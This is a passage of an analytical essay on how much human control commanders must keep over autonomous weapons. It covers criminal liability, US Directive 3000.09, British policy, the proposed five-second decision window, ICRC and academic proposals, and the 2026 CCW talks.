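Their legal argument is tentative. They admit that existing IHL hardly prohibits autonomous weapons that can follow its rules. They find more support in human rights law, particularly the right to life, but they call the obligation doubtful even there and would prefer states to agree on new rules. Removing the operator's chance to be merciful could not by itself put a commander in breach of IHL today.

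### What the commander could be prosecuted for

If the munition kills four people in a lorry, the commander has not necessarily committed a crime, even if the attack broke IHL. Heller explains that criminal responsibility depends on what the person intended or knew. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, or activates it knowing that a war crime is virtually certain to result, is guilty in the same way as someone who uses a rifle. Going ahead while aware that a crime could result is recklessness, which customary law sometimes treats as sufficient. But the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge.

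An honest mistake is therefore a defence, even if it was grossly negligent. Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is a tank. In another of his examples, a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot with only a few civilians nearby, and dozens more arrive while it is in flight. That soldier is not guilty of a war crime. By the same reasoning, the commander who sees the children leave the school after the munition is out of contact would not be guilty, if the commander had not known they were about to come out.

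The result would be different if the commander had read test reports showing that the munition mistakes buses for launchers, and knew that a bus was due on that street. A commander would struggle to claim ignorance if the weapon had struck the wrong vehicles in earlier attacks. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. An expected 0.20 deaths would be very unlikely to meet that test if the target were a working rocket launcher, but sending the same munition into a crowded market to destroy an empty launcher might.

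At an error rate of 5 per cent, a headquarters that approves 100 attacks without contact has a chance of over 99 per cent of at least one wrong hit, compared with 5 per cent for an officer who approves one. This alone would probably not be enough for a conviction, since any army that fires thousands of shells also knows that some will go astray. The approvals would be harder to defend if the headquarters knew which kinds of vehicle the munition mistook for targets and sent it into streets full of them.

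Reducing control can also reduce a commander's legal exposure when soldiers surrender. The duty to spare people who are hors de combat applies when an attacker should recognise their condition, but Umbrello and Wood note that attacking them is a war crime under the Protocol only if the attacker knows they are hors de combat. An operator who directs the munition at soldiers after seeing their raised hands has that knowledge, but a commander who has cut the link will never get it.

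Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, but replies that human soldiers do too. He thinks we should ask which of them will make such mistakes more often. Attacking without contact does badly by that test in this case, because over 100 attacks it hits the wrong target about five times instead of once. Probably none of those mistakes would lead to a conviction.

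A programmer who knew that the software confused police uniforms with military ones, and let the army use it anyway, might also be guilty of aiding a crime, even if the officer who activated the weapon did not know about the flaw. Military superiors can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing, even if they did not actually know. Prosecutors do not have to name the subordinate if they can show that the person belonged to a unit under the superior's control, but they must prove that someone committed a crime. If the programmer, the operator and the commander all made honest mistakes, their superiors cannot be convicted of failing to prevent a crime.

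## American and British policy: leaving the level of control to commanders

Because criminal law punishes few honest mistakes, much depends on the rules armed forces set for themselves before an attack. The United States and Britain both refuse to set a single level of human control for all weapons. In the American system, senior officials make some of the most important choices long before a field commander receives the weapon.

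### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Because the requirement covers what a weapon must allow people to do, it does not oblige anyone to approve each strike or watch the weapon in flight. Careful planning before launch may be enough, even if nobody can recall the munition afterwards.

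Other requirements are more specific. Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. In that case, a munition that has lost contact with its operator would have to break off.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon strikes only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition that searches a district for anything shaped like a rocket launcher is therefore autonomous, while one that homes in on a launcher an operator has selected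 is semi-autonomous.

The boundary is not quite that clear, because the semi-autonomous category also includes munitions that find their target after launch, if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected target will be in the sensor's view. A commander who knows exactly where the launcher is could send such a munition without a radio link, and under American policy an operator would still count as having selected the target. But if the launcher drives off, the munition may lock on to a crane lorry in the same place.

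The category matters because autonomous weapons generally need a special review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve the weapon before formal development. Before troops receive it, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its design and planned use account for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have examined it. They must review it again if engineers substantially change the software, or if the military wants to use the weapon in very different surroundings or against very different targets.

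Certain defensive weapons are exempt from this review. An operator must supervise them, they must strike equipment and not people, and their purpose must be to stop urgent or massed attacks on bases or on ships and vehicles with people aboard. Phalanx qualifies. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. A Harpy-type munition would not qualify, because it searches for radars to attack and nobody supervises it. American policy therefore treats defence more leniently than attack, although IHL does not. The exemption removes only the senior review, and the requirements for testing, human judgement and compliance with the law still apply.

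The directive requires designers and testers to minimise failures, which include jamming and lost communications as well as software errors. It defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so weapons do not have to avoid attacking altogether. The definition does not permit a commander to give up oversight whenever the mission would otherwise fail, because it sets a standard for weapons in general and does not change the duty to take feasible precautions in each attack.

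### What the field commander decides

The directive does not list a field commander's powers, but they can be inferred from the duties it sets for combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run American operations in a region or a domain such as space. Combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in line with the weapons' design, testing and approval, and their subordinates cannot have more freedom than they do.

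| Decision | Who makes it | What a field commander may change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a weapon may select its own targets | Designers and senior reviewers | Nothing |
| The targets, missions and surroundings it is suitable for | Senior reviewers | May narrow them but not widen them |
| When troops may use force | Higher command, through the rules of engagement | May add restrictions |
| Which approved weapon and mode to use in an attack | Usually the field commander | May choose freely within the rules above |
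| Where and how long the weapon searches | Usually the field commander | May choose freely within the weapon's approval |
| Whether to launch or cancel | The field commander, subject to orders and the law | May always decline an unlawful attack |

The invented munition has one mode that needs an operator's approval and one that works without contact. If the reviewers approved both modes for use in cities and the rules of engagement do not restrict them, the commander may switch off contact without asking anyone. If they approved the mode without contact only for open country, the commander may not use it in the residential district, however important the launcher is. A unit's technicians also may not load new software that lets a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets, because that would create a new autonomous weapon.

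Higher command can also take the choice away during a war, as the US Air Force did in 2003 when it barred Patriot crews from firing without its authorisation. But reviewers in Washington assess a type of weapon for use in a type of environment. They cannot know when children leave a particular school, so protecting those children still depends on the officer who sets the weapon's search area.

### The waiver for urgent military need

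The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but only if the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews requests it. The directive sets no test of urgency and no expiry date for the waiver. A field commander would have to persuade one of these officials to make the request, which is impossible in the four minutes before a launcher drives away. The waiver can get a new weapon to troops quickly, but it gives a commander no power to drop oversight in the middle of an attack.

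Formally, the waiver removes only the review. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgement and be tested. But senior officials use the review to check that the weapon meets these requirements, so after a waiver the troops must rely more on the organisation that built and tested it.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon's developers do not always follow its guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that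 helps staff follow the principles had filled three of its ten approved posts.

The audit covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage, and included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, so it cannot show that reviews of autonomous weapons are lax. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring to reveal when a new environment has made a weapon less safe than in tests.

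Americans for Responsible Innovation gives an example of this. Project Maven, a Pentagon program for recognising objects in images, was trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, staff tried to use it to track refugees, but it worked badly until they added satellite images of Ukraine. A commander who moved a targeting program from one war to another could make the same mistake with worse results.

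### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. As of March 2026, the latest version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

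The memorandum gives the drafters two aims that may conflict. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition that is out of contact. The drafters could decide that limits set before launch are enough control, or restrict such munitions to particular places.

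Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly troops and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel the Americans. This gives a commander a military reason to keep control, because one wrong strike could lose the United States a base that may matter more than the target.

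In a letter to the armed services committees that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Members of Congress have proposed putting parts of it into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved text that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The text would exclude a munition built without a link, but it might not stop a commander from switching off a munition's link, because the weapon would still "allow" supervision.

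In the House of Representatives, Barrett's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a ban on using AI for "offensive lethal force" by autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgement. This first draft let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban. A draft dated a week later, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), replaces the waiver with a definition of autonomous weapons. But it takes this definition from Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", so the Pentagon could narrow the ban by changing its own directive.

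The Pentagon is reorganising to field such weapons faster. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 29 April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress he would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare within an existing one. On 30 September he presented a more ambitious plan, which The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes as a separate command under a four-star officer that would build autonomous systems and supply them to the whole military. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law, but Vincent writes that Congress must authorise it.

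The directive binds every combatant command, so the new command would not by itself give field commanders more freedom. But according to the memo that Vincent obtained, the new command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Its leaders will have good reasons to ask for faster reviews, and probably for waivers.

### The legal argument for flexibility

American policy can leave the level of control open only if the law does too. Eric Jensen, an American law professor and former army lawyer, argues that it does. He thinks Article 57 sets out what attackers must achieve, such as verifying targets and avoiding excessive harm, but does not require a human to select and engage each target. The drafters in 1977 assumed that people would make those decisions because nothing else could. A state may require human judgement as a matter of policy, but Jensen does not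 think that IHL already does.

Jensen's view is consistent with Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", because the officer who activates the weapon is a person who decides upon an attack. The obvious objection, based on that wording and the fact that a machine cannot bear a legal duty, shows that someone must make a legal judgement, but not that they must make it just before the strike.

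The absence of a general rule does not settle what a particular attack requires. Article 57 does not mention binoculars either, but an attacker who has a pair and could easily use them to tell a bus from a troop carrier must do so. Likewise, a commander must keep an operator who would prevent hits on the wrong targets, if that is feasible. Jensen's argument refutes the claim that an operator is always compulsory, but it does not establish that a commander may dispense with one because the mission would otherwise fail.

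Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, made a related argument in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that an attacker should compare them with the available alternatives. Using an autonomous weapon can be lawful if it spares civilians as well as a human-controlled one does, and the law may favour it if it spares them better. This argument is persuasive within its limits, since it would be strange for a law meant to protect civilians to require the weapon that kills more of them.

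But attackers seldom have the evidence this comparison needs, and the side that wants to use the weapon usually runs the tests. The argument also gives little help to the commander whose mission is at risk. In the hypothetical city attack, the munition without contact destroys more launchers but kills more civilians, so it fails the requirement to spare civilians equally well. The commander would have to justify the extra deaths by the extra military success, which returns to the dispute about what "feasible" means.

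### "Good faith human judgement and care"

American diplomats defended this flexibility at a session of the government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 2 to 6 March 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

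The proposed words would change what a commander has to show. Good faith mainly requires honesty, so an officer who sincerely believes a street is empty acts in good faith, even if a two-minute drone flight would have revealed a queue outside a bakery. Requiring "care" might cover the failure to check, depending on how much care the rule demanded. Requiring "control" would raise the separate question of whether anyone could have stopped the munition once the queue became visible.

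According to the Lieber Institute, the delegation relies on three arguments. The first is that existing IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. Jensen's position is slightly different, since he denies that the law requires human judgement in selecting targets. The two views are compatible only if a commander can make all the necessary judgements before activating the weapon, which is hardest when the weapon will search a town for a long time.

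The delegation also argues that fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who accept none. The concern is real, particularly where the enemy jams every communications link. But an attacker must take feasible precautions whether or not the enemy does, and the size of the handicap depends on the standard. A rule that exempted defence against incoming missiles would handicap American forces much less than one that required manual control everywhere.

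The third argument is that commanders and operators remain accountable. Accountability may make officers more careful, but it cannot replace the chance to stop a mistaken strike. The Lieber Institute's article cites Israel's use of Lavender as a reason to doubt that flexible judgement can last through a long, intense war. It suggests minimum review procedures and stricter control for the riskiest functions, which would partly define what "appropriate" means.

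The article also says American policy requires that operators be able to intervene in and override a weapon when necessary. Directive 3000.09 requires less than that. It calls for clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, but it treats weapons that an operator can override during an attack as only one kind of autonomous weapon. American policy permits the others if they pass the review.

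The US government also resists limits from its suppliers. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon rejected contractual restrictions that the AI company Anthropic wanted on fully autonomous weapons, and insisted on access to the company's AI for any lawful use. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. This is reasonable, because a firm's executives should not be able to stop a lawful defence of a base. But it means the limits on fully autonomous weapons have to come from the law, the Pentagon's own policy and the officers who use them.

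### Britain's version

British policy also sets no fixed level of human control. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this involvement may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore satisfy the policy while using a munition that is out of contact, if the limits on its search area and targets were tight enough.

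A British defence minister has reportedly said that a human must be in the loop, but also that it must be possible to remove the human when required. Both statements can hold only if the first describes normal practice and the second an exception. The policy's effect then depends on who may decide that removal is "required", and for what reason. A ship's captain with ten seconds to stop a missile has a stronger case for removing the human than a commander who would like to hit a launcher today instead of tomorrow.

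In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Without a definition, it is harder to tell which weapons the promise of human involvement covers. Ministers can reasonably answer that a definition might soon be out of date or might include old systems such as Phalanx, but the American directive has had one since 2012 and exempts Phalanx.

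Britain has less legal freedom than the United States because it has ratified Additional Protocol I with the balanced definition of "feasible". A British commander therefore cannot treat removing the operator as lawful just because policy allows it and the mission requires it.

### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress limit some of this flexibility by requiring a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule if the mission made it necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay.

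Americans for Responsible Innovation bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people understand a situation. With less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture. Extra time improves their understanding, but less so after about seven seconds. The research includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe. Five seconds may be too short for many targets, because working out whether a van is civilian or military is harder than noticing that a car ahead is braking.

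The group admits that operators need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine, as well as enough time. But its own account of the Patriot accidents casts doubt on its proposed minimum of five seconds. It argues that when crews have ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes is meaningless. If so, a crew with five seconds has no meaningful control. The group also says that the crew who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the RAF inquiry found that they had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, they had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired on a friendly aircraft.

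A five-second window would at least prevent the fastest kind of automatic attack, with little delay. In the invented city attack, the munition has 96 seconds to search and dive, so the window would use about 5 per cent of that time. In five seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 139 metres, and an operator has enough time to see a bus beside the launcher and call off the strike. The window would not have improved the Israeli officer's reported checks of Lavender's names, which already took 20 seconds each.

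The wording of the rule would matter at least as much as the number of seconds it sets. If the weapon strikes when the operator does nothing, a distracted operator has in effect approved the attack. If the weapon waits for a decision, the operator has to take responsibility for that decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which is consistent with requiring the weapon to wait. The law would also have to consider how many targets the operator must attend to at once. If ten munitions find targets at the same time and one operator has five seconds for all of them, the operator has on average half a second per target.

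The main drawback of the rule is that it requires a working link. A window is useless if nobody can see the target or send an answer, so the rule would normally prohibit a munition that operates without contact unless a commander waived it. Commanders would seldom need the waiver when oversight is easy, since waiting five seconds would make little difference to them. They would use it when the enemy is jamming the link or tracking its signal, which is also when nobody can correct the weapon's mistakes. A waiver that depends only on mission necessity therefore permits most of what the rule forbids in the cases where the two sides disagree.

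It would also give the decision to the people under the most pressure to complete the mission. Under Directive 3000.09, only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, and under Barrett's first draft only the Secretary could have waived the ban. Those officials are too far away to judge a target that will disappear in four minutes, which is a practical reason to trust someone closer. But a commander who has spent a week hunting a launcher is badly placed to judge impartially whether catching it is worth the extra risk to a neighbourhood.

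The duty to notify Congress keeps some of the rule's value because it identifies who made each decision and would reveal a unit that waives the rule every day. But a notice that arrives after the first strike does not protect the people under it, and members of Congress may stop reading the notices if hundreds arrive each month. The exclusion for defence could create another gap if it covered whole systems instead of particular uses, because troops can take some defensive weapons into an attack.

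Congress could make the waiver harder to abuse by requiring the commander to record why no other weapon, method or time would do, and what recent evidence shows about civilians in the area. It could also limit the waiver to that area and make it expire within hours. A commander facing a launcher about to fire on a town could often meet those conditions quickly, especially if staff had prepared the evidence beforehand, but a commander who merely wanted to destroy a parked launcher before the end of the day would find it much harder.

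## Proposals for limits that a commander could not waive

The waiver in the proposed five-second rule would leave the decision to an officer who badly wants the mission to succeed. Two Italian academics, the ICRC and the states negotiating in Geneva have drafted limits that would apply regardless of what a mission needed. None of these drafts is law. The Geneva text is the most likely to become law, and it leaves commanders the most freedom.

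### High control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, reject a single level of control for every weapon. They criticise a Dutch proposal that would treat careful planning before launch as enough, because a weapon that searches for a long time may meet civilians the planners did not expect. But they think requiring manual control everywhere would ban ship defences that few people object to.

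Under one proposal, a person must by default select each target and start the attack, or choose among targets that a program suggests (levels 1 and 2 of the five-level scale). States could agree on exceptions for particular types of weapon and uses, each written as an if-then rule. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the level of control.

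| If | Then |
|---|---|
| People knew of the target in advance and could map it | Level 3 is enough: a person confirms that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful |
| The weapon attacks people, or vehicles or sites with people in them, where there are no civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | At least level 3: a person checks whether anyone is hors de combat before approving |
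| The weapon only defends a site or vehicle with people in it | Level 4 may be enough: a person supervises and can veto |
| The weapon loiters, has learned how to make its decisions, or works in a swarm | A strong reason to return to level 1 or 2 |
| Nobody is involved after activation (level 5) | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so narrow that every choice of target is traceable to a person |

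The rule for planned targets would have allowed an autonomous weapon to attack the Grdelica bridge in 1999, since NATO knew where the bridge was. But someone would have had to confirm shortly before the strike that no train was coming.

The hypothetical attack on a rocket launcher in a residential district would not qualify for an exception, because the launcher appears suddenly, civilians live all around it, and the munition loiters. The mode without contact is level 5, so the commander may not use it. The mode with operator approval is also ruled out. It is only level 3, because the software finds the launcher and the operator just approves the strike. The operator would have to pick out the launcher in the video, which would take more of the 96 seconds available.

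The rules would apply regardless of how important the launcher is or whether the attack would fail with an operator. If keeping the link to the operator would let the launcher escape, the commander would have to attack it some other way or let it go. States would have weighed military need when they agreed on the exceptions, and the commander could not weigh it again.

Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box that its operator has drawn on the map. Brimstone does not loiter, so an operator would waste the missile by firing it without good reason to think that a target was there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would still not make it an exception, because the missile chooses what to hit. The same reasoning would probably rule out a search of only two streets, which a commander might argue is narrow enough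 to count as a human choice of target.

They add that in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version of the Brimstone missile that let a person select the target by laser, because the autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. This shows that an air force at war can decide it needs more human control. The case is weaker evidence about a war between large armies, where many of the vehicles in the area the missile searches would be enemy tanks.

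The proposal would still allow most munitions that follow a target a person has already picked. Amoroso and Tamburrini put these at level 1, along with a salvo of missiles that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves. The Ukrainian drones that lock on to a tank before jamming cuts the link would therefore be allowed, although nobody can call them off in the last few seconds.

In other cases the proposal seems too strict. A munition searching for a warship's radar over empty ocean endangers hardly any civilians, but the proposal would still require a person to take part in choosing the target, because the munition loiters and the ship has sailors aboard. That requirement mainly protects the sailors. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend it partly because they think a moral agent should make decisions about people's lives, and partly because somebody must be answerable if the weapon carries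 out an unlawful attack. Those are serious reasons, but in this case they will not convince a commander who cares only about sparing civilians.

The exceptions could also be hard to obtain. If every state had to agree, Russia could block an exception for a new gun that protects NATO ships from Russian missiles. States could avoid this by writing the exception for ship defences into the treaty from the start and allowing a large majority to add others later.

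### The ICRC's bans and restrictions

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and how many times they strike, and require people to supervise them and be able to intervene.

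The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) explains the restriction on targets with the example of a civilian bus. The bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A missile launcher does not change status in this way. The restriction would also have ruled out an autonomous attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if army vehicles had been refuelling there.

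The rule is simple to apply, but it does not remove every danger, because a tank looks the same after its crew have abandoned it and a family has taken shelter behind it. This is one reason for the separate restriction on places where civilians are present.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It is concerned about wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire such weapons. The proposed ban would depend on what a weapon is designed to target, so one designed to target tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have people inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve an attack on a tank.

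The table applies both proposals to offensive missions in which nobody can intervene after launch.

| Mission | Amoroso and Tamburrini | ICRC's full recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A drone follows a tank that a pilot has locked on to | Yes, as level 1 | Outside the rules, because a person chose the target |
| A munition searches for a warship's radar over empty ocean | No | Possibly, if its effects are predictable, the search is limited and supervision is not feasible |
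| A munition searches for a rocket launcher in a residential district | No | No, because civilians are present |
| A munition searches for ordinary supply lorries on an empty road | No | No, because such lorries are not military by nature |
| A drone searches trenches for individual soldiers | No | No, because it targets people |

Only the limit in the second row depends on what the mission needs. The ICRC would require the power to intervene to the maximum extent feasible, so a commander could argue that supervision was not feasible because a radio link would warn the ship. That argument can excuse a lack of supervision only where few people other than the crew are at risk. The other limits have no such qualification, so a commander could not send a weapon to search a town without contact, even to save the mission.

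The ICRC asked for less than this in August. It proposed adding two clauses to the Geneva draft, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and one restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Neither would prohibit using autonomous weapons near civilians. The attack in the residential district, the hardest case in this dispute, would comply with both clauses because a rocket launcher is military by nature. Its lawfulness would still depend on the general rules about precautions and proportionality. The ICRC may have judged that states would not accept more.

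### What "context-appropriate" allows

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

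The clause on the human role in the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) began with the words "Context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts then reworked it several times, and the report they adopted in September 2026 uses the phrase "control and human judgment". OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a South Korean campaigner who attended the talks, quotes a sentence that Ireland and Norway had spent several days pressing for. According to that sentence, "regardless of how control is exercised", people need to judge which measures are necessary to comply with IHL "and to implement such measures in practice".

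The word "context-appropriate" had worried some participants from the start because it does not specify which parts of the context count. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, such as before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the final week, contains several answers. Canada's delegate said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Israel's delegate said that people might exercise judgement in designing the weapon, setting its operating limits, planning the mission and deciding to activate the weapon.

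The ICRC's delegate accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. The ICRC holds that people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they can do partly by limiting its targets, area and duration beforehand. The clause therefore does not prohibit level 5. A munition that nobody can contact could satisfy it if the commander had set tight enough limits.

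It is less obvious that the commander may loosen those limits because the mission requires it. "Context" could mean only factors that affect the danger to protected persons, such as the number of people nearby and how well the weapon recognises its target. On that reading, the limits would be stricter in a crowded market, and the commander could not loosen them because the launcher was about to escape. "Context" could also include the urgency of the mission and the enemy's ability to detect a radio link, which would give the commander a stronger case for cutting the link.

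The final sentence helps somewhat because it ties the measures to compliance with IHL. A commander may not drop a measure that IHL requires, however urgent the mission. But IHL requires only feasible precautions, and the clause leaves open whether a precaution that would defeat the mission is feasible. Drafters could settle the point by listing the factors that count as context and stating that the risk of losing the target is not one of them.

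Because of the words "in practice", an officer who decides that the search must stay within two streets has to program that limit into the munition, and one who decides that somebody must be able to stop the attack has to keep that possible. In the September debate, New Zealand had worried that the duty would end once the commander had made a judgement, a concern the ICRC's delegate shared.

Delegations also argued about whether to put "control" before "human judgment". According to OhmyNews, the United States led the states in favour, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Israel's delegate said that the single phrase "human judgment and control" could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Egypt objected that with "control" first, a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a machine with safety devices. The added sentence largely meets Egypt's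 objection, since people must exercise judgement whatever form the control takes, but it does not satisfy those who wanted somebody to supervise the weapon in flight.

Four practical measures accompany the general clause, and states disagree about how binding they are. The ICRC's delegate said that every autonomous weapon needs all four, although the details will vary, and noted that the draft sets no maximum area or time. Canada's delegate did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional. Under Canada's reading, a commander could limit an attack's duration but not its area, and so let a munition search a whole city for ten minutes.

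### The definition of September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life.

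The word "capable" matters for weapons with more than one mode. Before the group adopted the text, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function (a United Nations transcript). The munition in the city attack would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator is approving its strikes, because it can also work without one. A commander could not avoid the rules by arguing that the munition has a link to an operator, and the rules would already apply when the commander decided whether to switch that link off.

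Sari warns that the definition may be too broad. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated", meaning that the weapon could not work without them. The new wording requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any of several sensors may supply the target, it could be impossible to say in advance which sensors are part of the weapon. States might then have to legally review equipment that nobody considers a weapon.

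The definition excludes systems that attack a target or "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. Pakistan, the ICRC and several other delegations wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan's delegate feared that a state could exclude a weapon from the definition by describing everyone who matches its target profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, as a specific group. OhmyNews reports that the original wording stayed and concludes that the danger remains.

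The chair's statement reduces that danger. He said that the phrase refers to a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, and not to a whole class of targets. This closely resembles the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. But his explanation is not part of the text, and a state that wanted the wider meaning could argue that only the text counts.

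Earlier drafts would also have restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, but this limit was dropped. The December draft contained a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, which would have kept such weapons out of commanders' hands. The chair removed that paragraph from the draft he circulated on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. In another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but welcomes the definition, the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and the statement that compliance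 requires human control and judgement.

Some governments joined the consensus but denied that it changed anything. Türkiye's delegate said the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting a week later that states themselves should decide the forms and methods of control (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). On that view, a government could let its commanders cut the link whenever it considered the attack lawful.

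### The vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution calling on CCW states to negotiate additional rules. allAfrica reports that the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

That is 92 per cent of the states that voted or abstained, but the resolution is not binding, and its opponents include some of the states most likely to use these weapons. The opponents also belong to the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision. After the September talks, Human Rights Watch cited a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that put 70 of the 128 CCW members in favour of negotiations, which is a majority but far from a consensus.

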